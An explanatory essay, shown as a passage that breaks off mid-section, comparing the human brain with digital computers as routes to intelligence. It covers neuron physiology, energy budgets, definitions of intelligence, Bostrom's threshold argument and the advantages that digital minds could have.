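# Is the Biological Brain the Best Route to Intelligence, and Are Humans the Most Intelligent Systems Likely to Arise on Earth?

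## What the two questions ask

Biological intelligence is the capacity of living things, above all animals with nervous systems, to learn, solve problems and reach goals. The most capable example so far is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have tried to produce the same capacity in computers, which is called artificial intelligence (AI), and biologists have learned enough about genes and nerve cells to consider improving biological intelligence. These developments raise the questions of whether computation by living cells is the best possible way to produce intelligence or another substrate (the physical material in which a computation runs) could do better, and whether humans will remain the most intelligent systems to arise on Earth.

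Whether the brain is the best route to intelligence is a question about what is possible, while the question about Earth's future concerns what will happen. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) found that disputes over the future of AI turn on several disagreements: whether non-biological intelligence is possible at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology tends to follow. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who held that for technology to radically transform humanity, superintelligence has to be feasible and current technological trends have to continue. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

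Answering one question does not settle the other. A better substrate than living cells might exist but never be used, because it costs too much, governments forbid it or a catastrophe comes first. Even if living cells are the best substrate, something smarter than today's humans could appear, since people might alter their own biology. A machine with a worse design than the brain's could also surpass it by being much larger. Confidence that something is possible has also been a poor guide to when it will happen. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, as the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) recall in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*.

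### Four meanings of "best"

The word "best" is also ambiguous. It can mean the highest ability a design reaches, regardless of the resources it uses. It can mean ability per watt. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) scores a system on a list of tasks and relates that score to the combined energy use of its software and hardware. "Best" can also mean sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Or it can mean how easily a design can arise through evolution or engineering.

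One system can reach a higher level of ability than another while gaining much less ability per unit of experience. AlphaGo Zero, a program built by the AI laboratory DeepMind, plays Go better than any human, but it played 4.9 million games against itself to reach that level, according to the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Someone who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 219,000, so the human brain gains far more ability per game.

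The energy comparison is less clear-cut. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while the brain uses about 20 watts, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. At that rate, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, nearly 300 times less than GPT-3's training. But engineers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. Which of the two uses energy more efficiently depends on how many copies engineers run and what each copy can do.

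Brains have one undisputed advantage in how easily they can come into existence. Evolution produced them without a designer, whereas no one has proposed that computer chips could arise on a planet without an intelligent species to build them. Once such a species exists, the comparison changes, because engineers can work much faster than natural selection. Creating a system and running it take different amounts of resources. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture and needed about a billion times as many to train.

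Even strong evidence that the brain is near the limit of energy efficiency therefore wouldn't show that nothing can be smarter. A machine could also outperform every human without the brain being a poor design for an animal that has to live on what it can eat.

### How neurons and chips compute

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that sends them. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride different on the two sides, which creates a voltage. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. At the axon's tips, the spike lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals into the narrow gap at a synapse, the junction with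 the next cell. Those chemicals raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of that effect, called the synapse's weight, changes with the past activity of both cells, which is one way brains learn.

In this simple picture each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and either fires or stays silent. Real neurons also communicate through chemicals that diffuse widely, through direct electrical contacts and perhaps through the electric fields around them. The specialists Carlsmith consulted disagreed about how much these other signals matter for performing tasks. Knowing the parts of a nervous system has also not yet been enough to understand how the whole works. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of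 conditions.

The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between about 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. The comparisons between brains and machines involve factors of ten, so an error of this size makes little difference to them.

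Synapses are even harder to count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates their number by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the result because each synapse belongs to two cells. If a neuron has 7,000 synapses on average, 86 billion neurons have about 300 trillion in total, and commonly used estimates range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second in bursts, but their average rate across the whole brain is probably between 0.1 and about 1 spike per second.

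The brain's thickest fibres, insulated by a fatty sheath called myelin, carry spikes at up to about 100 metres a second, but few connections come near that speed. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, stimulated the brains of 17 patients through implanted electrodes and timed the signals along four major bundles of fibres. They found mostly slow connections and a few fast ones. Within the cortex, spikes can be very slow. *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* reports estimates of 0.1 to 0.36 metres a second for sideways signals in the visual cortex of cats. The conventional figure for the brain's power use is 20 watts, although *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25 watts and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12.

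A digital chip is built from transistors, electrical switches that are either on or off. Engineers wire them into circuits that perform simple logical steps on ones and zeros, and combine those steps into arithmetic. A clock keeps the circuits in step, typically ticking more than a billion times a second. Signals between chips travel through cable or optical fibre at around 200 million metres a second, about two million times faster than the fastest nerve impulse. Most AI systems today are artificial neural networks, which borrow the weighted sum from neurons. The chip multiplies input numbers by stored weights and adds up the results.

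Chips use energy mostly to move numbers around. Adding two numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. The brain largely avoids fetching weights from memory because its synapses both store the weights and apply them, though it uses a lot of energy on other kinds of communication. Neither kind of hardware can go below the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information.

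Digital hardware also has an advantage unrelated to speed. People can copy a program with everything it has learned, pause it, and move it to a newer machine, which nobody can do with a brain.

Researchers who want to compare brains and computers on one scale usually count FLOP/s, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. With 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, a brain handles between 10^13 and 10^15 synaptic events each second. If a computer needs one to a hundred operations to reproduce each event, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers it plausible that computing power in that range is enough to match human performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 below 10 per cent. The Frontier supercomputer reaches 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but draws a million times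 as much power as the brain. Carlsmith warns that all such comparisons assume enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software.

### Defining and measuring intelligence

Psychologists and computer scientists have never agreed on what intelligence is. By 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Many share the idea, adequate for ordinary purposes, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals or solve problems across many different settings. A pocket calculator is not intelligent by this definition because it only does arithmetic, however well.

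Other definitions also consider the experience or resources a system uses. François Chollet, an AI researcher, ties intelligence to how well a system generalises and acquires new skills relative to the experience it needs. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines it as adaptation with limited knowledge and resources. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) surveys both definitions. Anyone who adopts one of them will rate the brain higher, relative to machines, than someone who looks only at results.

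In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) Legg and Hutter turned the core idea into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, any rule that picks the next action based on the history so far, and μ is an environment, a world or task that responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

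V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment, which is never more than 1. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward stays within that limit. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^−K(μ) halves an environment's weight with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E, with simpler environments counting more.

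The formula ranks some agents as one would hope. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because almost every environment contains some regularity that the table can exploit. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined mathematically and that no computer can run, ranks highest. Legg and Hutter could not tell where a human would rank. They suggested that people, with brains specialised for human senses, might not score especially well against some learning algorithms.

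Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. They admit this and answer that a definition need not also be a practical test. A more serious problem is that the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes the shortest program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on that length, so a shift of 20 bits can change the weight a millionfold. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a perverse choice of machine can push AIXI's score almost to the minimum, and that a suitable choice can bring any computable agent's score close to the maximum.

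Dominitz and Manski object to the preference for simplicity itself. Legg and Hutter defend it by pointing to intelligence tests: asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Dominitz and Manski reply that people differ over what counts as simple, and that nobody has given a serious reason to believe simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. Their objection works well against reading Υ as a measure of success in the actual world, but has less force against the informal definition, which they welcome. The most useful point for comparing brains and machines is that Υ has no term for energy or computing time, so it measures highest ability but not the other senses of "best".

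### One person, an organisation, or humanity with its tools

Whether something is "smarter than humans" also depends on which humans it is compared with. The comparison could be with a single person, with a large organisation such as a company or research field that pools the work of thousands, or with humanity and its tools, including libraries, laboratories, computers and any AI people can use.

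The choice of which systems to compare can decide the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Organisations reach goals that no member could reach alone, such as designing and building an airliner. If organisations count as systems, no individual human has been the most intelligent system on Earth for a long time. If the comparison is with humanity and its tools together, almost nothing could surpass them, because each better machine becomes one of the tools.

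In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to exceed people on many of those tasks, since existing systems already do. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. A program that is superhuman in only one domain, such as AlphaFold in predicting the shapes of proteins, does not qualify as ASI.

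To make that standard definite, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Even 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work in that time. An ASI would reliably beat such groups and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The scenario limits the experts to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI when adding a large group of humans no longer improves its performance. They set it aside partly because it wrongly suggests that people would then have no role, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they value.

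Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a system that equalled human experts in every field would surpass any one person in breadth but still fall short of ASI. They are also comparing collectives on both sides, because they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

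## The view that human intelligence is an evolutionary accident far below the maximum

The best-known version of this view comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thinks humans are far from the smartest species that biology could produce. He suggests they are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and hold this position because they got there first. The same sentence appears in his *Science AMA series* (2014), a question-and-answer session with Reddit users.

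Bostrom's sentence is about living things, so its truth doesn't depend on computers. Many people who place human intelligence far below the maximum make the broader claim that a machine could be far more intelligent than any brain. The two claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the other.

### The threshold argument

Bostrom's sentence condenses an argument about timing, which runs roughly as follows:

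1. A species can start a technological civilisation only once its intelligence passes some minimum level.
2. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, in small steps spread over many generations.
3. Once a species passes the minimum, its culture changes far faster than its genes, so civilisation arrives before evolution can raise intelligence much further.
4. The first species to start a civilisation is therefore only slightly more intelligent than the minimum.
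5. The minimum lies far below the highest intelligence that a living brain could have.
6. The first species to start a civilisation is therefore far below that maximum.

The claim that culture outruns genes has the most obvious support. People began farming roughly 12,000 years ago, only 400 to 500 generations, and have since developed computers with brains much like those of the first farmers. But culture is far older than civilisation. Human ancestors were making stone tools more than two million years ago, and their brains grew much larger after that, so genes and culture changed together for most of human evolution. If better toolmakers and learners left more children, selection may have carried human ancestors well past the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation before farming began.

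The long delay before farming also raises doubts about the threshold. People with skeletons broadly like those of people today lived about 300,000 years ago. If intelligence had been the only thing missing, civilisation would probably have followed much sooner. The crucial abilities may have evolved late and left little trace in bones. Alternatively, people may already have had them but lacked something else, such as a stable climate, a dense population or enough accumulated knowledge. In that case, humans may have been above the minimum for a very long time.

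The argument can survive without a sharp threshold, though in a weaker form. If greater intelligence only makes civilisation more likely in any given millennium, a less intelligent species might start one by luck while a more intelligent one failed to for a long time. The first species to succeed could then fall anywhere in a broad range of intelligence. Calling it the stupidest possible would be an exaggeration, but it would still be surprising if it were the smartest possible, unless that range reached the biological maximum.

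A species also needs more than intelligence to start a civilisation. Readers commenting on *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay about how hard intelligence is to evolve, pointed out that dolphins have no limbs for fine work and that octopuses die after mating, which makes it hard for them to pass on a culture. A species held back by its body could keep getting more intelligent for millions of years, and if its body later changed, it would start a civilisation with more intelligence than it needed. This is less likely to be true of humans, because primates had grasping hands long before any of them had large brains.

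The essay also bears on whether humans were merely the first to reach their level of intelligence. Great apes are clever, but they share a recent ancestor with humans, so they add little evidence about how often intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs. The last ancestor humans share with octopuses lived much earlier, and was probably less than a centimetre long with the simplest kind of brain. Since both dolphins and octopuses became clever, the essay takes them as evidence that evolution can reach the dolphin's level fairly easily. That fits Bostrom's picture of several lineages becoming more intelligent and one reaching the human level first. However, the essay leaves open the possibility that the step from dolphin to human could be very unlikely.

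The inference assumes something like a single scale of intelligence, as the author admits. Bostrom's sentence also needs such a scale, because "stupidest" ranks species. But an octopus may be good at solving puzzles and poor at dealing with other octopuses. If abilities differ in kind, the timing argument covers only those that civilisation requires, perhaps language, planning and learning from others. Humans could be near the minimum needed in those and anywhere in the rest, and another species might have built a civilisation with a different mix. There would then be no overall ranking in which humans could be the stupidest possible species or the smartest, though each of their abilities could still have room to improve.

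The biggest gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how far the maximum lies above the minimum. Even if the claims about timing are all correct, they show only that humans are near the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires. If the chemistry of nerve cells happened to cap intelligence just above that level, humans would also be near the maximum.

In a passage of his book reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom argues that there is plenty of room above human intelligence. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, with some differences in wiring, and he takes the gap between the two species' achievements as a sign that minor changes can have major consequences. The comparison probably overstates what a slightly better brain would do, because much of what humans achieve depends on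 knowledge that earlier generations built up, and a person who grew up without any of it would invent very little. Biological evidence on the drawbacks of larger brains is needed to judge whether evolution could have produced a better one.

### What natural selection rewards

Natural selection keeps traits that help an animal leave descendants. Extra intelligence spreads only if it helps reproduction enough to outweigh the extra food, time and risk it requires, so natural selection does not push intelligence towards its maximum for its own sake.

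Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he argued that competition between warring bands of human ancestors had selected for survival, which meant fierce loyalty to one's own group and indifference or worse to everyone else (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He was explaining human character, but the same reasoning applies to human thought.

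*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) collects examples of how human reasoning falls short. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Asked how much a company will grow in five years, they may instead judge how fast it has grown so far. Some researchers also think people evolved to hold socially useful beliefs even when those beliefs are false. For example, someone who overrates their chances of success may win allies more easily.

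Overconfidence and hindsight bias tend to be weaker in people with higher general intelligence, which suggests that limited computing capacity causes at least some human errors. This supports Bostrom's view more directly than the social examples do. If people at the higher end of the normal range make fewer of these errors, a more capable brain of the same general kind might make fewer still.

However, the fact that evolution selects for reproduction doesn't prove that human intelligence stopped far below its limit. A comment on *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* raises the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people became clever mainly by competing with one another for status. If that is right, each gain in intelligence made rivals cleverer and further gains more useful, so selection could have pushed the human brain close to the limit of what the body could support.

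Evolution can also only modify parts that an animal already has, and each change must leave an animal that can live and breed. It can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a very different one might be better. Engineers can escape a local optimum by discarding the design and starting again.

The vertebrate eye is the standard example. The light-sensitive cells lie at the back of the retina, so light has to pass through layers of nerve cells to reach them. The nerve fibres that carry the signals run over the front of the retina and leave the eye through a hole, which creates a blind spot because it has no light-sensitive cells. Octopuses separately evolved a similar eye with the light-sensitive cells in front and the fibres behind, so they have no blind spot. Many biologists concluded that the vertebrate retina is wired backwards, and that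 evolution kept it because no series of small, useful changes could turn it round.

Later work made the retina a less clear example of poor design. Long support cells called Müller cells run through the retina and guide light to the light-sensitive cells, much as optical fibres would, so the layers in front scatter less light than biologists had supposed. The arrangement also keeps the light-sensitive cells next to a rich blood supply and a tissue that recycles their worn-out parts. These may be advantages of the design, or they may be later adaptations that compensated for a poor one. Either way, the arrangement is less harmful than it first appeared, which is a reason for caution about calling any feature of the brain a mistake.

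Bostrom notes that seeing a scene in three dimensions takes an enormous amount of computation, yet feels effortless because the brain has specialised machinery for vision. Human brains also seem to have specialised machinery for language and social life. They have none for engineering, computer programming or business strategy, which became important too recently for it to evolve, so people use slower general-purpose thinking for these. Bostrom argues that a mind with specialised machinery for such subjects would have a big advantage over human minds. Evolution might produce such a mind in a species that lived among computers, but it would take a very long time.

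### What a digital mind could have that a brain cannot

The largest gap between brains and the best possible minds may come from the material brains are made of. Bostrom's chapter lists ten advantages that a digital mind would have, many of which concern speed and size. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore involve no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, which suits recognising a face but not a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

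Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Bostrom calculates that if a signal must make a round trip between any two parts within 10 milliseconds, a brain whose fibres all carry signals at 120 metres a second can be at most about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. Most fibres are much slower. At 12 metres a second, the maximum volume falls a thousandfold to about a tenth of a litre, which is smaller than the human brain.

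Sotala shows how a small difference in speed adds up: a mind that thinks 10 per cent faster than another gains more than an extra month every year. But he also warns that extra processors may not produce extra speed. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors complete it faster than one processor does by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 95 per cent of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 20 times as fast, and a million are hardly any faster, because the remaining 5 per cent must run in sequence. More processors might let a mind consider more possibilities at once without making it think faster.

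The other advantages Bostrom lists are in software. Engineers could experiment on a digital mind, for example by adding simulated neurons to one region, far more easily than on a living brain. They could also make as many copies of it as their hardware allowed. Copies that shared a goal could avoid the conflicts of interest that hamper human groups. Sotala compares making a copy with raising a child, who takes two or three decades to become productive and has cost American parents between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years.

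Software can also improve faster than hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A single problem is weak evidence of how quickly a whole mind could improve, but it shows that better algorithms can do much more with the same hardware.

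Sotala points out that many of these advantages depend on people, or the digital mind itself, understanding how that mind works. General intelligence may have a compact theory that would make improvements easy to find, or it may be a collection of special tricks that would be slow to improve. Large neural networks have made this caveat more important. Engineers know the code that runs such a network, but its abilities lie in billions of learned weights that nobody can read like ordinary code. Sotala's list therefore looks stronger today on exact copying, which doesn't require understanding the network, than on planned redesign, which does.

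Genewein and colleagues made a more recent list of six advantages, all of which grow as computers become more powerful. The first is the speed of input and output. Language models already take in several books within seconds, and with suitable sensors and machinery a digital system could also interact with the physical world at high speed.

More computing power can speed up an AI system's internal processing by making each chain of reasoning run faster or letting more chains run at once. Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns, partly because of Amdahl's law, but they still consider this a major advantage because a brain can't add processors.

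People can hold only four or five items in working memory at once, according to AI Impacts' reprint of Bostrom, while a computer's working memory grows with its hardware. Today's AI systems have also memorised large parts of the internet. The same passage from Bostrom gives an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone. That figure covers what people accumulate in a lifetime, and Bostrom thought it unclear whether anyone fills the available space, so it is weak evidence about the brain's capacity.

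The fourth item is the ability to move to newer machines, possibly while the system is running or with its parts spread over several kinds of hardware. The fifth is exact copying, including memories, which lets engineers start more copies when there is work for them and stop them afterwards.

The last item in the list is sharing experience, which Hinton considers decisive. A neural network learns by making small changes to its weights. If thousands of identical copies each study different data, engineers can average their changes and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from what the others read. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

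Human brains can't share knowledge this way because each brain's connections fit only that brain. A teacher has to put their knowledge into words, and a sentence carries about 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an account of Hinton's lecture at Queen's University in Canada. If brains could share knowledge directly, in Hinton's comparison, a thousand students could each take a different course and all end up knowing the content of every course.

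Such sharing has limits. Averaging works only between copies with the same structure, and Genewein and colleagues note that watching a recording of someone else's decisions may not teach a learner everything that making those decisions would. A chatbot's broad knowledge is no sign of high sample efficiency, because the chatbot has read far more than any person could.

Genewein and colleagues also list disadvantages of digital systems. Analog computing, which represents numbers by continuously varying physical quantities such as voltages, could in principle use less energy than digital computing. Digital machines must also convert signals between analog and digital form whenever they interact with the physical world. Hinton agrees that analog computing can use less energy, but he thinks digital computing is worth the extra energy because what analog hardware learns is tied to one particular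 device and is lost when that device fails.

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people think well partly because they communicate so slowly. He calls the ratio of a system's computing capacity to its rate of input and output its embodiment factor. This ratio is high in people, who can compute far more than they can take in or express. To understand and predict one another, they therefore have to build rich internal models and compress what they know into abstractions. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data might never need to form such abstractions, or might form very different ones.

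Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to use human abstractions, at least to some degree, but leave open whether that is enough. Engineers could also deliberately narrow a machine's communication if a bottleneck turned out to help, while it is hard to widen a person's. Lawrence's argument is therefore better evidence that a digital mind might need a particular kind of training than that it could not equal a human mind. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for collections of AI systems. They expect the ceiling to depend on diminishing returns and limits to computing power.

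### Who holds the view today

Shane Legg, a co-author of that list and a co-founder of DeepMind, made the case from physics in a podcast episode, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). He compared a brain with a data centre in four ways:

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About a million |
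| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 per second | 10 billion per second | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 10 million |

Legg answered "absolutely not" when asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit. His comparisons of power and weight show that a machine can be far larger than a brain, which is a reason to expect higher ability but not a better design, since 200 megawatts would also run 10 million human brains. His comparisons of frequency and signal speed are stronger evidence, because higher frequencies and faster signals would let a machine of that size work as one system, while 10 million people have to coordinate by talking and writing. Legg acknowledged that some tasks require so much computation that even a superintelligence might not do much better than people on them.

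Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, estimates the possible speed advantage of machines over brains. It compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second at most. If reproducing the effect of one spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a billion operations a second would be enough for a million sequential spikes, 10,000 times as many as a neuron can fire.

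Yudkowsky and Soares count only the work of carrying the information in a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation this takes, though they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand sequential steps. The calculation also leaves out the time a chip spends fetching data from memory. It is best read as an estimate of what transistors allow, not of how fast any existing AI system thinks.

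Hinton told the Big Technology podcast that he had long believed making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, until he realised that sharing weights gave digital systems something "much better than our brains". At the New York conference in 2026, he guessed that AI would become much more intelligent than humans, and that the gap between the best AI and Albert Einstein would close over about 20 years.

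Lichtenberg reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, replied that language models are not beings but "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of beings. Marcus mainly objected to treating AI systems as beings with an inner life. This objection does not count against Hinton's prediction, because a system without any experience could still outperform people at solving problems. Marcus also argued that people build mental models by living in the world while language models memorise text, which is relevant to how capable such systems could become.

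The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, agrees with Bostrom that greater-than-human intelligence is possible but disagrees with him about biology. In *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, Rees argues that no astronomer can regard humans as the culmination of evolution, because the Sun is less than halfway through its life. Evolution therefore has time to produce something smarter, though it may not. Rees expects greater intelligence to come from technology instead. He thinks that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, that humans may already be close to those limits, and that electronic computers don't face them. An article he co-wrote for Scientific American predicts that AI's thinking will eventually far exceed that of organic brains. If Rees is right, humans could be close to the smartest species biology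 allows and still be far below what machines could reach.

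## The view that the brain is already close to the best practical design

Rees thinks that chemistry and metabolism limit organic brains. Others accept the same constraints but are impressed by how well the brain works on so little power, and they think engineers will find it very hard to improve on.

Supporters of this view start from the brain's energy use. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. In infants the share is closer to 50 per cent, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). When food is scarce, an animal whose brain does the same job on less energy is more likely to survive, and natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to remove waste from nervous systems. If most of that waste is gone, an engineer who had to build a mind with the same power supply and similar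 parts would end up with something like a brain.

That conclusion is only that the brain is the best design for the power and materials it uses. Evidence of efficiency can't show that the brain is the best possible design.

### Where the brain's energy goes

Cells power their work with a molecule called ATP, which they make from glucose and oxygen. Neurons use much of their ATP to run the pumps in their membranes. Every signal lets sodium into the cell, and the pumps use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they remove.

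*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, 2001) estimates how much energy one spike uses in the rodent cortex. The spike travels along about 4 centimetres of thin axon. Charging the membranes of the whole cell takes at least 288 million sodium ions. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this minimum by four because sodium and potassium flow in opposite directions at the same time and partly cancel out. Removing the sodium takes 384 million ATP molecules. The spike also reaches about 8,000 sites that can release the chemical glutamate, and about a quarter of them do. Each release uses about 164,000 ATP molecules, mostly to remove the ions that enter the receiving cell, so the releases together use another 328 million. One spike therefore uses about 710 million ATP molecules.

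Attwell and Laughlin estimated that signalling uses 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second and including the energy needed to keep cells ready to fire. Upkeep, such as making proteins, adds about 10 more. The total of 40 is near the middle of the range of 33 to 50 that other researchers had measured in rats. By this estimate, signalling uses about three-quarters of the energy in grey matter, the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. Of this, 47 per cent goes to spikes, 34 per cent to the effects of glutamate on receiving cells and 13 per cent to keeping cells ready to fire.

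Later work lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) reports that a spike lets in only 25 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum, whereas Attwell and Laughlin had assumed four times the minimum. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a revised rodent budget in which a spike uses about 119 million ATP molecules, less than a third of the original figure. In this budget, spikes use about 20 per cent of the grey matter's energy, and their effects on receiving cells use about 50 per cent. The correction strengthens the case that the brain is economical, because it means neurons waste much less energy on each spike than researchers had thought.

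Quanta Magazine reports that the brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy during demanding tasks than at rest, because most of its signalling and upkeep continues whatever a person is doing.

The brain's energy budget also limits how many neurons can be busy at once. By Attwell and Laughlin's figures, if rodent neurons averaged 18 spikes a second, rodent grey matter would use energy as fast as the hardest-working human muscle can sustain. A spike uses more energy in the human cortex, where neurons are larger and have more synapses. By similar accounting, the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only about one spike per neuron every six seconds. If a busy neuron fires 16 times a second, only about one neuron in a hundred can be busy at any moment.

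Attwell and Laughlin used a simple model to show how a brain can work within such a limit. Suppose it has to represent 100 different situations, one at a time. It could give each situation its own neuron, which takes 100 neurons with one active. Or it could use pairs: there are 105 ways to choose two neurons out of 15, so 15 neurons are enough. If *R* is the cost of keeping a neuron ready and *A* is the extra cost of making it signal, a code with *N* neurons, of which *k* are active, costs

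$$N R + k A$$

The table gives this energy use in units of *R*. In Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget, *A* equals *R* at 0.62 spikes a second, 6.4 times *R* at 4 spikes a second and 64 times *R* at 40.

| Active neurons | Neurons needed | Cost at 0.62 spikes a second | Cost at 4 | Cost at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 106 | 164 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 28 | 143 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 29 | 202 |
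| 4 | 9 | 13 | 35 | 265 |

At 4 spikes a second, the most energy-efficient code represents each situation with two active neurons out of 15, and uses about a quarter as much energy as giving every situation its own neuron. With 10,000 situations, the energy saving rises to about 200-fold. Attwell and Laughlin predicted from this that no more than about 15 per cent of neurons should be active together. The model leaves out noise, and a real brain may need spare neurons so that one faulty signal doesn't change the message.

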